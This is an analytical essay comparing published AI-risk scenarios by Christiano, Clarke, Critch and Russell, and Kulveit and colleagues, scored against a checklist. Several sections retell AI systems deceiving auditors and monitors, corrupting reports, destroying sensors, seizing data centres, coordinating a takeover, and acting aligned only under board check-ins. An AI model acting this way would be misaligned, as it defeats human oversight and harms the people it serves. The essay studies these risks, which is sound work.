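Clarke wasn't sure that one-for-one replacement would last. He pointed out that human institutions are built around learning, so people start at the bottom and earn more freedom as they gain skill and trust. An AI "CEO" could copy itself into the intern's job. If one-for-one replacement is a poor way to organise AI systems, competition may push institutions towards arrangements that outsiders find harder to follow. Shah didn't expect a CEO system to copy itself into other jobs. He imagined something more like AI graduates of particular college courses, which an employer would copy as needed. He still expected institutions to consist of separate parts, but said his argument for this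 wasn't especially strong.

PredPol is a case of replacing individuals. It took over one task that human analysts had done in Los Angeles, choosing hot spots, and everyone who could object still worked there. Clarke's dependency and opposition mechanisms mostly need the other kind of replacement, in which few people who know the work remain. His police example therefore shows a department at the start of the process he describes, and he gives no example of one at a later stage.

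### People who keep fixing the problem

Christiano published a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021), in April 2021. "Outer" means that the machines pursue what their training rewarded, but the training rewarded the wrong things. He made the technical problem harder, society more competent and the ending worse than he expects, each at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile, so the story isn't his central forecast.

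Machine learning starts to run factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. It invests people's money, designs drones for defence contractors and helps the US Department of Defense decide what to buy and how to deploy it. At first this makes sense to people. Investors can see huge solar farms going up and are afraid of missing out. But soon nobody can say why one robot design is better than another, or follow the argument for an investment, so people judge the machines by results. Consumers like the products, the numbers in investment accounts go up and US cities survive in elaborate war games.

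Then things go wrong. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report without any actual revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, as long as they can corrupt the outgoing messages to make everything look fine.

People respond sensibly by penalising an adviser when a fraud is discovered later, correcting the factory's figures and using satellites to check on the city. They also audit the auditors, and an office camera records anyone who threatens one. These fixes work, and models learn that a good early report isn't enough because nothing can look suspicious the next year either.

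This story answers the optimists among Christiano's earlier critics, who had argued that people would notice the harm and correct it. In the story, people do so for years. But a machine can avoid the penalties either by behaving well or by making sure nobody ever finds out about the harm, and people can't tell which it has learned.

The protections gradually become as hard to understand as the factories. At one point drones can steal, kidnap and extort, and nobody can tell who is responsible, so every city needs automated defences. New rules then make attacks easier to trace. Humans don't know how the rules work, only that there are many more cameras and that whoever sends a drone will have to pay for the damage. Nobody really understands the treaties between states either, but no one is dying, so they seem to work.

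People also train watchdog systems to warn them of hidden dangers. At first the warnings are understandable and lead to real changes. Later the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story, and nobody can tell which stories are true. Some auditors always report no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem that they can't demonstrate in a way a human would understand.

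In the end, machines insert weaknesses into the sensors or destroy them. They seize data centres, replace the training data with endless good news, and stop or kill any humans who try to intervene. None of this appears in any report. This version includes a violent takeover. Carl Shulman had complained that the 2019 story misled readers by leaving one out.

One reader asked why an inspector AI wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan. Christiano replied that if an AI could explain the danger clearly, people would already have trained some systems to do so. The plan must therefore contain steps that look harmless to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than he expects by default, and the ending depends on it. Another reader said the story reminded him of the run-up to the 2007–2008 financial crisis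 and would read about the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI". That is true of much of the middle, where investors make money from things they don't understand. It is much less true of the end, where AI systems destroy cameras, which financial products can't do.

### Amazon, the Pentagon and China

Amazon appears in a single clause, as a company that everyone knows pays off its shareholders. It makes no decision in the story and nothing goes wrong at the company, so Walmart could replace it without changing the story.

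The Department of Defense matters a little more. It hands over a specific decision, which weapons to buy, and later has an army that its own commanders can't understand. Its mistakes are also harder to detect. Amazon's customers know within days if their parcels haven't come, but the department judges its drones by war games, and nobody in the story has seen how the drones would behave in a real war. Any military in peacetime would have this problem, so the plot needs a defence ministry, but it could be any country's.

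China and the United States do affect the plot. Midway through the story, people are frightened and still understand enough to shut everything down. The US doesn't do it because stopping alone would make it militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems can give it good forecasts of what would happen if China continued. Commenting on this point, a reader suggested that the two sides could use AI negotiators to agree on a halt and AI-designed systems to enforce it. Christiano thought this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. The 2019 version said only that any state that slows down will fall behind, but this one identifies which states would have to sign the agreement.

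### How the rewrites score

| Question | Part I (2019) | Clarke (2020) | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 1 | 2: police departments, Facebook | 2: factories, investors, the US military |
| Decision | 1 | 1: mostly "using algorithms" | 2: which drones to buy, where to invest |
| Measure | 2 | 2: reported crime, clicks, profit | 2: account balances, audits, war games |
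| Reason for handing over | 1 | 2: budgets, targets, a chief's career | 2: fear of missing out, fear of China |
| Check | 1 | 2: regulators under pressure from lobbyists, a chief who would pay for acting | 2: auditors, cameras and watchdogs that people can't verify |
| Harm | 1 | 1: four possible futures | 1: humanity dies or loses all control |
| Irreversibility | 1 | 2: lost skills, systems that resist a repair | 2: captured sensors and data centres |
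| Evidence against | 0 | 1: slower or narrower AI | 1: slower AI |

Clarke's Facebook example alone would earn him a 3 for naming the deployer, but most of his strands name only a type of organisation. His low score for naming the decision is more surprising, because the police example seems specific. He says who uses the software and why they keep it, but he doesn't say that it influences where patrols go. A reader has to learn that from The Markup's reporting.

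Neither rewrite improves the account of the harm. Clarke described four possible outcomes. Humans might slowly die out, as insects are doing now, or live long, healthy lives in addictive but unrewarding virtual worlds. They might keep some influence over a future that is better than the present but uses only 1% of what the universe has to offer. Or the machines' proxies might, after enough correction, capture most of what people value. Clarke thought Christiano had the 1% future in mind but couldn't see why it was the most likely. To show how widely the results of a bad proxy can vary, he compared CompStat, which he suspected had made cities less safe (his source was a podcast), with the pressure on academics to publish, which does some harm but plausibly more good.

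Clarke wrote that he could imagine completely changing his mind if he knew more about how fast AI will improve and how general it will be. He also suggested looking for historical cases in which his mechanisms failed to produce lock-in. Christiano said that much slower progress would make his story significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems. He guessed that going from a slightly weird world to an unrecognisable one would take between 3 and 30 years, and in his story it takes about 3. These conditions are too broad for anyone to check against a particular police force or factory.

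Christiano's two stories differ most in what fails. In the 2019 story, people choose poor proxies and lose the ability to fix them. In the 2021 story, people keep fixing the proxies, but the cameras, audits and reports that should reveal trouble fail. Clarke and Martin describe the difference using a window through which the AI systems view the world. They think the window in the 2019 story is so wide that life goes on looking fairly good to humans, while the later one is smaller and easier to fool. That reading is odd, given how many instruments people install in the 2021 story. The more important difference is probably that machines build and maintain those instruments.

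That makes buying the sensors the most important handover in the later story, but Christiano doesn't identify who decided to buy them, writing only that they "were built and deployed by machines". A city council might have chosen the cheapest contractor, or a defence ministry might have let its procurement software choose. The council could require human inspection in its next contract, but the ministry would first have to stop letting the software choose.

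### Christiano's later talk

Two years later Christiano gave a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023), that added decision domains but no deployers. In it, AI systems run warehouses and data centres, write most code, handle complicated litigation, make most trades and manage most investment firms. Christiano mentions Amazon again, but only to say he wouldn't understand what was going on in one of its warehouses. His story starts when AI is already in use almost everywhere and nothing bad has happened yet, so the handovers come before it. He says AI will probably become able to take over unless "we" deliberately change how we deploy it, but he doesn't specify who would have to change what.

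The new element is that many systems fail together. If a single AI misbehaves, others can stop it or warn people. The danger comes when all the most capable systems share the same flaw. Christiano compares this to a coup, in which each participant stays loyal while they expect the others to crush a revolt, and joins when they expect the others to join. A war could trigger such a revolt by making it harder for humans to respond. A few systems could also trigger one if their strange behavior convinced the rest that humans were losing control.

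Under this account, the supplier may matter as much as the deployer. Two police departments with different chiefs and budgets could fail on the same day if they had bought the same software. The checklist would not identify the shared supplier, because it covers who deployed a system but not who made it.

The talk also comes closer than either written story to identifying evidence that would count against it. Christiano put the probability of his conclusions in the tens of percent. He said that if the problems are real, researchers will probably get clear experimental evidence of them in advance, and there is a very good chance of fairly compelling demonstrations in the laboratory. Failing to find such evidence after a long, serious search would therefore be a reason to doubt his conclusions, so the talk scores a 2 on the last question.

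Christiano was less confident that people would act on such evidence. An audience member asked whether AI systems might take over one country first, such as North Korea. He replied that local failures could be a great source of evidence, but that developers would be tempted to train the next systems not to repeat them, and the systems might instead learn to wait for a bigger opportunity. He also predicted that if a language model threatened to kill a user's family, people would keep using language models.

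## Changing who automates first in the Production Web

Clarke and Christiano added actors to the proxy-optimization story, and Critch rewrote his own story to show that the actors can be swapped. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Critch posted on 31 March 2021, contains four versions of the Production Web. The versions differ in who automates first, which institutions keep up and how long everything takes, but humanity dies out in all four.

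### The four versions

Version 1a, the management assistant story, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Management assistants use it to analyse a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and to recommend more profitable decisions. Soon they manage staff directly, including some conflicts between colleagues, and in some companies they replace the chief executive. Companies that automate more get ahead because they respond faster, handle more deals and negotiate more creatively.

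The web of automated companies that trade with one another includes a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops an assistant for engineers that can also upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

Human-run banks are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail they rely on. The courts can't do much either, because antitrust policy is based mainly on harm to consumers, who are getting plenty of goods at very low prices. By the time people are certain that the companies are working against human survival, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out.

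In version 1b, engineers automate before managers do. The first product is a coding assistant, and companies that don't use it to develop their software fall behind. Some companies use it to build automated negotiators, since they still have to make deals with customers and other firms. Later, a company in the web builds software that decides what to produce next and gives instructions to the coding assistants. Critch mostly repeats 1a for the rest of the story, adding in brackets that governments fail to regulate the companies.

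Version 1c again starts with management software but assumes more capable banks and regulators. Some banks automate and keep up with the flow of transactions. Regulators demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either follow or become less significant. When people ask their governments to shut the web down, the governments find no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

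Version 1d is much faster, and it is the only version that names a company. CoinMart, which Critch invented, launches a digital currency called GasCoin on Day 1. On the same day, it releases free bargaining software to encourage people to trade in GasCoin, which would raise the currency's value. Developers use the software to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), organisations run by computer code. The DAOs search the web for businesses that could profit from working together, connect them by email and take a cut in GasCoin.

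There are five DAOs by Day 30 and dozens by Day 60. By Day 90, many of them can model human institutions, including the stock market, extremely reliably. One sets up anonymous news sites and uses them to leak true information about companies in ways that make those companies more willing to deal with DAOs. By Day 150, almost every major company has an arrangement with a DAO.

In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys controlling shares in many major real estate companies and builds solar-powered homes to give away. Ten carpenters working with robots can finish a house every six hours, and by the end of month 12 the project is completing 100,000 houses a day. House prices fall, so many homeowners receive free cars and yachts to keep them from asking for regulation. Early in the second year, a DAO persuades the leaders of every nuclear power to disarm,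 sending lethal drones to some of them. Three DAOs then cover the Earth with factories that build more factories, and the story ends the same way as 1a.

### Scoring a company name and a timetable

| Question | 1a (management software first) | 1d (CoinMart) |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | 2: materials, real estate, construction and utility companies | 1: "developers" |
| Decision | 2: managing staff, negotiating deals | 2: brokering deals, buying real estate companies |
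| Measure | 1: profit at first, later "maximizing production" | 2: earnings in GasCoin |
| Reason for handing over | 2: automated rivals make deals faster | 2: commissions for the developers, profitable deals for companies |
| Check | 2: auditors without a paper trail, antitrust law | 1: some worried officials |
| Harm | 1: humanity dies out | 1: humanity dies out |
| Irreversibility | 1: well-defended facilities that people depend on | 2: factories that build factories, in fortified sectors |
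| Evidence against | 0 | 0 |

Both versions total 11 out of 24, so the name and the timetable don't raise the overall score. CoinMart publishes the software but doesn't deploy it. Developers do that, and Critch doesn't say who they are. CoinMart couldn't take the code back from them. Version 1a names no companies, but a reader can at least tell which industries' boards would have to reverse the decision.

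The timetable doesn't make 1d easier to test either. It counts days from the software's release but gives no date for that release, so nobody can say that Day 90 is late until somebody releases the software. Critch also writes that he takes no position on exactly how fast the story could happen.

### The argument for exchangeable actors

Critch doubts that dealing with one AI system or company at a time would stop the process, and he suspects that restructuring society could be easier. He doesn't set the argument out formally, but it seems to assume that the outcome stays the same when different actors carry out the steps, and that the swaps he tries represent the real range of ways automation could happen. If both assumptions are true, acting on one firm or system won't avert the outcome, because another will take its place.

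In his account, competitive pressure to produce stays constant. He compares it to a control loop, a mechanism that keeps correcting a process back towards the same result, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If engineers automate before managers, or banks automate instead of losing their customers, the pressure still favours whoever produces faster.

Critch still gives individual actors some weight. He says that explaining the catastrophe by the agents and explaining it by the pressure are compatible, as chemistry and biology are. The first explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He calls both kinds of intervention valuable and "arguably necessary".

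The premise that the outcome stays the same after each swap is hard to test with stories, because the author decides how they end. Critch gives all four versions nearly the same last sentence, and in 1b and 1c he replaces whole passages with a note that the details are as in 1a. The rewrites show that he could imagine the same ending after different beginnings. We would learn more if he had tried a swap that prevented the catastrophe and explained why.

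Still, 1c gives the most believable reason for its ending. Someone might object to 1a that banks and regulators would adapt. In 1c, Critch lets them adapt, but countries then undercut one another. This changes the remedy as well as the actors, so an official who wanted to prevent the catastrophe would have to know which story was coming true. A law that made companies keep readable accounts might help a great deal in 1a, but in 1c regulators already receive detailed reports, and countries need an agreement not to compete by loosening their rules.

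Critch makes a similar substitution in his flash war story. A second version replaces automatic retaliation with human teams who watch the warning systems and have public instructions to retaliate if they perceive an attack, and everyone still dies. This substitution seems less convincing, because people don't always act on a warning. In 1983, when a Soviet computer reported incoming American missiles, the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm.

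The premise that the exchanges cover the real range is weaker. Critch chose them, and he kept fierce competition and rapid adoption in all four versions. In none of them do customers refuse to deal with companies run by machines, or does a town own its water supply. Utilities are part of the Production Web, and a water company with a local monopoly doesn't lose its customers to a faster one. tkgilbert had named monopolies and unions among the things that matter more than particular firms, but neither varies across the four versions.

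Critch himself gives a reason to doubt that the pressure works the same way everywhere. Citing policy work by Hunt (2020), he says that companies have sometimes raced to improve their standards and that competition probably works differently in different industries. He also says that some robust processes are good, such as the market in regulation proposed by Clark and Hadfield, where competition would produce better ways of controlling AI risks.

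Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would apply only to actors that others can replace. If one construction company refuses the software, another can take its contracts, but no country could easily take the place of the United States. Carl Shulman made a similar argument in the comments, pointing out that the US, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, out of about $130 trillion worldwide. So a handful of governments could force a slowdown. They are few enough to bargain with one another, and he thought they would want to prevent their own deaths, much as they have avoided nuclear war.

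Critch asked how confident Shulman was that the American and Chinese cultures would not race to give up control over their technology. Critch put the chance that such a race between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century at 10% or more, and the chance of a takeover by a single power at most at about 3%. Shulman answered that the US and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but they probably wouldn't. They were now discussing what two particular states would do, although version 1c mentions only "some countries".

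### Where an aligned company would go wrong

The longest argument in the comments was about whether the Production Web shows a failure of coordination or of intent alignment. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought it was an ordinary case of misaligned AI, since the management assistants and DAOs don't pursue their owners' goals. Critch asked her to name a particular decision by one system that showed this. Christiano agreed with Kosoy, but said it was hard to tell whether any particular decision was misaligned because the story describes so few decisions. In the checklist's terms, Critch had said who automates but not enough about what the software then decides.

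Christiano asked where an aligned company would use its resources against its shareholders' interests. Such a company would also be fully automated, trade with the rest of the web and produce about as efficiently as possible. But its shareholders don't want production for its own sake. If food and oxygen became scarce, he would expect the company to work as hard to secure them as to build factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening.

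Critch's answer describes the handover more specifically than any of the four versions. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly for what Critch calls "alignment check-ins". The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it, and Critch hints that antitrust law is part of the reason.

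This answer includes a deployer (the board), a decision (how often the software must consult the board) and a reason for handing the decision over. Someone could test it by reading a company's minutes to see whether the board reviewed fewer of the software's decisions each year. The original post has none of these details, and Critch supplied them only because Christiano kept asking.

Christiano thought the chief executive in this example was plainly misaligned. If it behaves well only when the board can check, and understands that its actions will lead to the board members' deaths, it is a central example of what alignment research is supposed to prevent. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so in his view each board accepts a system that serves it slightly less well than before. Another commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small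 team can do one in a couple of days, the system is probably only slightly misaligned. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort used to train the system, Christiano's description fits better.

Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. For example, a company can raise its share price by poisoning the place where its shareholders live. This is a good partial reply to Christiano, because automated companies could copy the behaviour of existing ones and still harm their owners. But it explains pollution much better than extinction, since it's difficult to see how a company would keep up its share price while the air ran out.

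Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure would be. Christiano imagined an economy where people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, this person's share of it would have fallen by about half. In a simple model where wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved, the person's share of the economy is multiplied by 10,000 to the power of −0.04/0.99, or about 0.69, so it falls by less than a third. Christiano concluded that keeping people safe and comfortable costs companies too little for competitors to drive them out, unless alignment itself turns out to be expensive.

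Critch replied that the disadvantage might be small in the long run but still matter early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group within one of them cares only about power and efficiency and makes the whole culture more productive, so the other culture copies it to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm anyone. Christiano didn't see why the power-seeking group would be more productive, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. He asked for a concrete example of how rival industries in the US and China would cooperate against their own countries. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained from it, but this doesn't really explain why they would let their customers die.

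One reader asked why the automated chief executives wouldn't negotiate a slowdown themselves, since the story depends on their skill at making deals. Critch argued that companies find it easier to bargain over simple objectives, such as production, than over complicated ones, such as protecting human values. That could be true, but it is a claim about how AI systems negotiate, and the story provides no evidence for it.

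Rohin Shah thought that the Production Web and the story Christiano published a week later both relied on failures of coordination and intent alignment together. If people solved either problem, he wrote, the stories would no longer seem very plausible. He guessed that extra technical research would do more good on alignment than on coordination, though he thought a researcher's own interests mattered more than this difference. Christiano agreed that AI poses risks besides misalignment, but believed that solving intent alignment would be enough to prevent the Production Web.

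On the published text, Christiano has the stronger argument. In 1a, the companies pursue objectives that no board chose and that are buried in "large and opaque networks of parameters". Critch's case is stronger where boards stop holding check-ins, because they know what they are giving up and can't hold back unless their rivals do. But he still needs to explain why a mostly aligned system would destroy the things its owners need to survive.

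### Companies that don't have to be efficient

In a later LessWrong review, one user called the post one of the most important ever written about AI catastrophe but found some of its assumptions unconvincing, mainly that a large part of the economy always can, and does, make the most efficient change. The reviewer pointed out that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers might object to automation. Another reviewer objected more broadly that the biggest problems do involve agents with goals and that the post distracts from them.

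Critch could reply to the point about efficiency that he doesn't need every company to automate. The web needs only enough automated companies to supply one another, and slow ones can join later, like the distracted walker who catches up with the group on the way to the restaurant. But this reply depends on how much later the slow companies join. If electricity companies take 30 years to hand over their decisions, people have that long to notice what is happening and change the rules.

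The reviewer expected more work on the scenarios to deal with most of these factors. That work would probably have to examine one industry at a time, because a supermarket has more to fear from angry customers than a cement manufacturer does. Industries that already let software set their prices would be an obvious place to start.

### The two stories in *TASRA*

Two years later, in *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) classified the ways AI could harm whole societies. Critch said the paper was partly a response to calls for more detailed accounts of how AI could go wrong. *TASRA* classifies harms by accountability, based on whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are united and whether they cause it deliberately. The first of its six types covers harm for which nobody in particular is primarily responsible, and two short stories illustrate it.

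In the story "Self-Fulfilling Pessimism", scientists release a free algorithm that predicts facts about a person from social media, CVs, browsing history and other information that anyone can find or buy. Employers use it to screen job applicants by asking whether each one is likely to be arrested in the next year. Courts and regulators try to ban this on privacy grounds but struggle because the information is publicly available. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some start stealing to meet their basic needs.

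Meanwhile the police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate. Unemployment predicts property crime, so the police suspect and arrest more unemployed people. Some of the arrests appear on social media, the algorithm learns from them, and those people find it even harder to get a job.

This story is more specific than any version of the Production Web. It has two kinds of deployer: employers, who hand over the decision of whom to interview, and the police, who hand over the decision of whom to investigate. The roles aren't interchangeable. If the police stopped using the algorithm, employers would still push people out of work and some of them into theft. If employers stopped, the police might still treat unemployed people unfairly, but arrests would no longer keep them out of work in the same way. So a rule for employers would probably do more to break the cycle, though it wouldn't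 matter which employer obeyed it first.

The other story in *TASRA* is a revised Production Web. The deployers are still companies in nearly every industry that hand over their management, but Critch and Russell changed some details that the 2021 comments had questioned. The companies now pursue a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the software learned by imitating human business leaders, instead of aiming loosely at production. This better answers Christiano's question about where the goal comes from, although it doesn't explain why companies with human status-seeking goals would let all their customers die.

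The software also recommends decisions that bring managers good publicity and chances to network, so managers have a personal reason to adopt it. The ending is also less certain. Humanity has to decide when and how to shut the web down by force. At best this brings decades of economic disruption and possibly famine, and at worst war with the companies or extinction.

However, the revised story goes further than the original on efficiency. Almost every company in the world either automates fully or fails, and those that keep human workers can't match their competitors' prices. Critch and Russell use the fossil fuel industry as a real example of how hard it is to shut an industry down. People built it, but oil companies have interfered with regulation so effectively that it is now very hard to close or even control. Critch and Russell recommend that regulators watch how companies' computer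 systems interact across the whole world, since audits of individual companies would miss the harm.

### Why Critch chose health care

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (October 2024), Critch explained his work at a health technology company. He put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at about 15%. He gave a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). He gave another 50% to "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without people. In that case, he expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050.

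Critch now separates industries by whom they serve. Health care, agriculture, food science, education, entertainment and environmental restoration serve humans and not machines, and he wants them to prosper so that powerful businesses have a commercial interest in keeping people alive. He describes this as regulatory capture on behalf of humanity, using the same methods that oil companies used.

He chose health care partly because humans are its final consumers and so still have some influence over it. He also jokes that the word "care" is in the name. He finds health an inspiring idea because cells, families and countries can all be healthy. He thinks helping patients is worthwhile even if humanity doesn't survive, and that a business that helps people can pay for its own growth. His company collects a patient's medical records, researches a question about their health and helps them prepare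 for an appointment with a doctor.

Choosing a sector doesn't strictly contradict the claim that actors are interchangeable. Critch had said that different agents could carry out the same steps, and had recommended changing the structure within which they compete. Strengthening a whole industry is a change of that kind. The plan wouldn't suffer much if his health company failed and another succeeded.

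But the choice does undermine the premise that his four versions cover the real range. If health care can protect people in a way that construction can't, the outcome depends on which industries grow. As long as patients have money to spend, competition rewards a clinic for keeping them alive, whereas a mine could sell all its output to machines. The 2021 versions replace managers with engineers and banks with automated banks, but the industries at the centre of the web are always ones that, like mining, could do without human customers.

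Critch had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about what drives the process. In the 2021 story, every board wished the others would stop. In 2024 he expected between 1% and 10% of humans to tolerate the replacement of humanity by machines, an attitude he calls "successionism", and to gain power as the replacement went on. He believed more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, already had this attitude, but he based this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not on a survey. If he is right, it matters a great deal who runs a company. Competition might still favour successionists, but voters and shareholders would have particular people to oppose.

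Commenters on the post doubted that the plan would work. One asked how humans could keep regulators on their side once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch had no model of how they could, and said humans must keep some of that power to avoid extinction. Another commenter thought that most powerful people would strongly oppose human extinction, so the harder problem was getting them to agree that it was coming.

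A third called the balance between industries that serve humans and those that serve AI "a suspiciously high level of abstraction" and expected a flaw to appear in the details. Health care, for example, includes insurers as well as doctors, and an insurer can use software to refuse payment for a treatment that the patient needs.

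## Gradual disempowerment: named domains, unnamed deployers

Critch expects clinics to keep treating people as long as patients can pay. Most people pay for things out of their wages, so in *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues ask what happens to those payments once nobody needs the patients' work.

People keep institutions roughly aligned with their interests explicitly, by voting, striking, boycotting companies or buying products that match their values, and implicitly, by being necessary. The paper's example of implicit influence is a cup of coffee. Farmers, agricultural scientists, logistics workers and baristas all help to supply it, mostly out of self-interest. None of them has to care about the customer, who can pay because she also does work that others will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this implicit influence because they have never seen a society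 without it.

This argument does not assume that institutions are kind. States have seized property and committed genocide, but even the worst needed people to run them, and they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs. AI could remove that limit by doing the work for which states need people.

### The economy

Companies would let AI decide whom to hire, what to invest in and which suppliers to use, and consumers would let it recommend what to buy. Software already makes some decisions about trading, logistics and product recommendations, though people still make most economic decisions. Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would go further. AI may come to make faster and better decisions than managers. A company can copy a trained system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers owe minimum wages and social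 security contributions for people but not for software. And once firms and students expect a job to disappear, they stop investing in the skills it requires. Clarke imagined medical schools closing after AI replaced doctors, but by this reasoning they might start to empty before then.

The paper cites labour's share of US GDP, which has held steady for over a century, as evidence that the economy depends on people. A sceptic can use the same fact to doubt that AI will reduce that share, because the century included tractors, assembly lines and computers. The authors answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, while AI may be able to do the harder ones too. That is a forecast, and the historical share can't confirm it. The authors also include a simplified graph, inspired by economists' simulations, in which wages rise while automation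 spreads and then collapse before it is complete. If the graph is right, several years of rising pay wouldn't show that workers were safe.

The milder outcome is *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Entertainment might still be very cheap, so someone who couldn't afford a home could have endless virtual worlds to explore.

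"Gradual Disempowerment" calls the deployers "firms", "businesses" and "investors". A hedge fund can let software choose its investments immediately, but a hospital that wants to replace its doctors has to satisfy a regulator first. Estimating how long the process would take, or finding where to interrupt it, would require treating the two separately.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves. Recipes, religions and political ideas spread from person to person, and those that help a community often spread further. Harmful ideas spread too, but those that ruined the people who held them tended to disappear when their community lost out to others. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on without human hosts, an idea could do far more damage and still survive.

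The decisions here are what gets written, what people see and whom they turn to for company. Consumers make many of these choices individually. A lonely person may choose a chatbot because it offers more patience and affection than he can easily get from other people. He can stop using it, but the company that runs it could withdraw it for everyone, which makes the company the deployer. The paper explains the company's reasons much less fully than the user's.

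The most specific example involves Microsoft. In early 2023 its Bing Chat sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile, defensive and occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. The authors say that Sydney did little harm and present it as an early case of a cultural pattern that machines reproduce easily.

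This is a real case in which Microsoft was the deployer, but it didn't hand over any decision about what later models would learn. The example also includes a check that worked, because companies now usually adjust their public chatbots to prevent the Sydney persona from appearing.

The paper's example of relative disempowerment in culture is the Indigenous peoples of North America. Many of their artists are producing remarkable work and reaching wider audiences with modern tools, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries where they live. Human culture might flourish in the same way beside a much larger machine culture. The example illustrates the outcome clearly enough, but it can't show how that outcome would come about, because Indigenous peoples didn't lose their influence by delegating decisions.

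### The state

States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that this need pushed governments to be more responsive. A ruler who wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. They say investment in education and the rule of law helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after two generations.

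Governments might let AI draft and interpret laws, decide court cases, watch the population and run autonomous military units. They might do so to compete with other states or to save money, but the most revealing reason is control. Human officials take bribes, build up power of their own and sometimes refuse orders, whereas a successfully controlled AI system would do none of these things. This motive doesn't depend on competition, so even a ruler with no serious rivals abroad could act on it. It also helps show who would want the change, since a president who distrusts his generals has more to gain from an automated army than they do.

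The main evidence about states comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. Citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the elites and the army loyal. "Gradual Disempowerment" uses this as the precedent for what could happen in states that live on taxes from AI profits.

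The comparison with oil states supports the argument about taxes fairly well, though it needs specific countries as examples. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, but it isn't a clean counterexample because it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens. It does suggest that institutions built earlier can survive a change in where the money comes from. The comparison doesn't show what happens when soldiers become unnecessary, because even the richest oil state pays people to guard its rulers, and those people can change sides. "Gradual Disempowerment" therefore offers an argument about incentives in the case of an automated army, but no precedent.

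### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues address the objection that each part of society can correct the others, as when voters make the government regulate companies that stop serving people. They reply that one part can also harm the others through the same connections. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to influence both government policy and public attitudes.

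In the tobacco case, a correction did come, after a great many deaths. Many governments taxed cigarettes, banned advertising and restricted smoking in public places, and smoking declined in many countries. "Gradual Disempowerment" could still account for this, because the correction plausibly came through voters, doctors and officials whom governments still needed. The case therefore doesn't show whether the paper's view or the more hopeful one is right.

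"Gradual Disempowerment" also argues that a remedy in one domain can weaken people's influence in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes the AI companies to pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem of lost income, but the government no longer depends on its citizens for money, while they depend on it for nearly everything. If it later cancels an election, they can't threaten to withhold taxes, because they no longer pay them. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains more power over what they can say and read.

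This is more useful than the general warning that everything affects everything else, because it tells a finance ministry what to look for in its own plans. The ministry could, for example, pay citizens from a fund that ministers can't stop or reduce. "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't go into that detail. It calls for research on how to align "complex, interconnected systems" and says that limits on AI's influence will probably be stopgaps.

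### The score

| Question | Answer in *Gradual Disempowerment* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Firms, states, consumers | 1 |
| Decision | Hiring, choosing suppliers, drafting laws, judging cases | 2 |
| Measure | Profit, growth, engagement, efficiency | 1 |
| Reason for handing over | Cheap copies of experts, military rivalry, officials who can't rebel | 2 |
| Check | Strikers whom employers can replace, soldiers whom the state no longer needs | 2 |
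| Harm | People lose influence and perhaps the means to live | 1 |
| Irreversibility | A state that can stop protests before they start | 2 |
| Evidence against | Things to measure, but no result that would refute the story | 1 |

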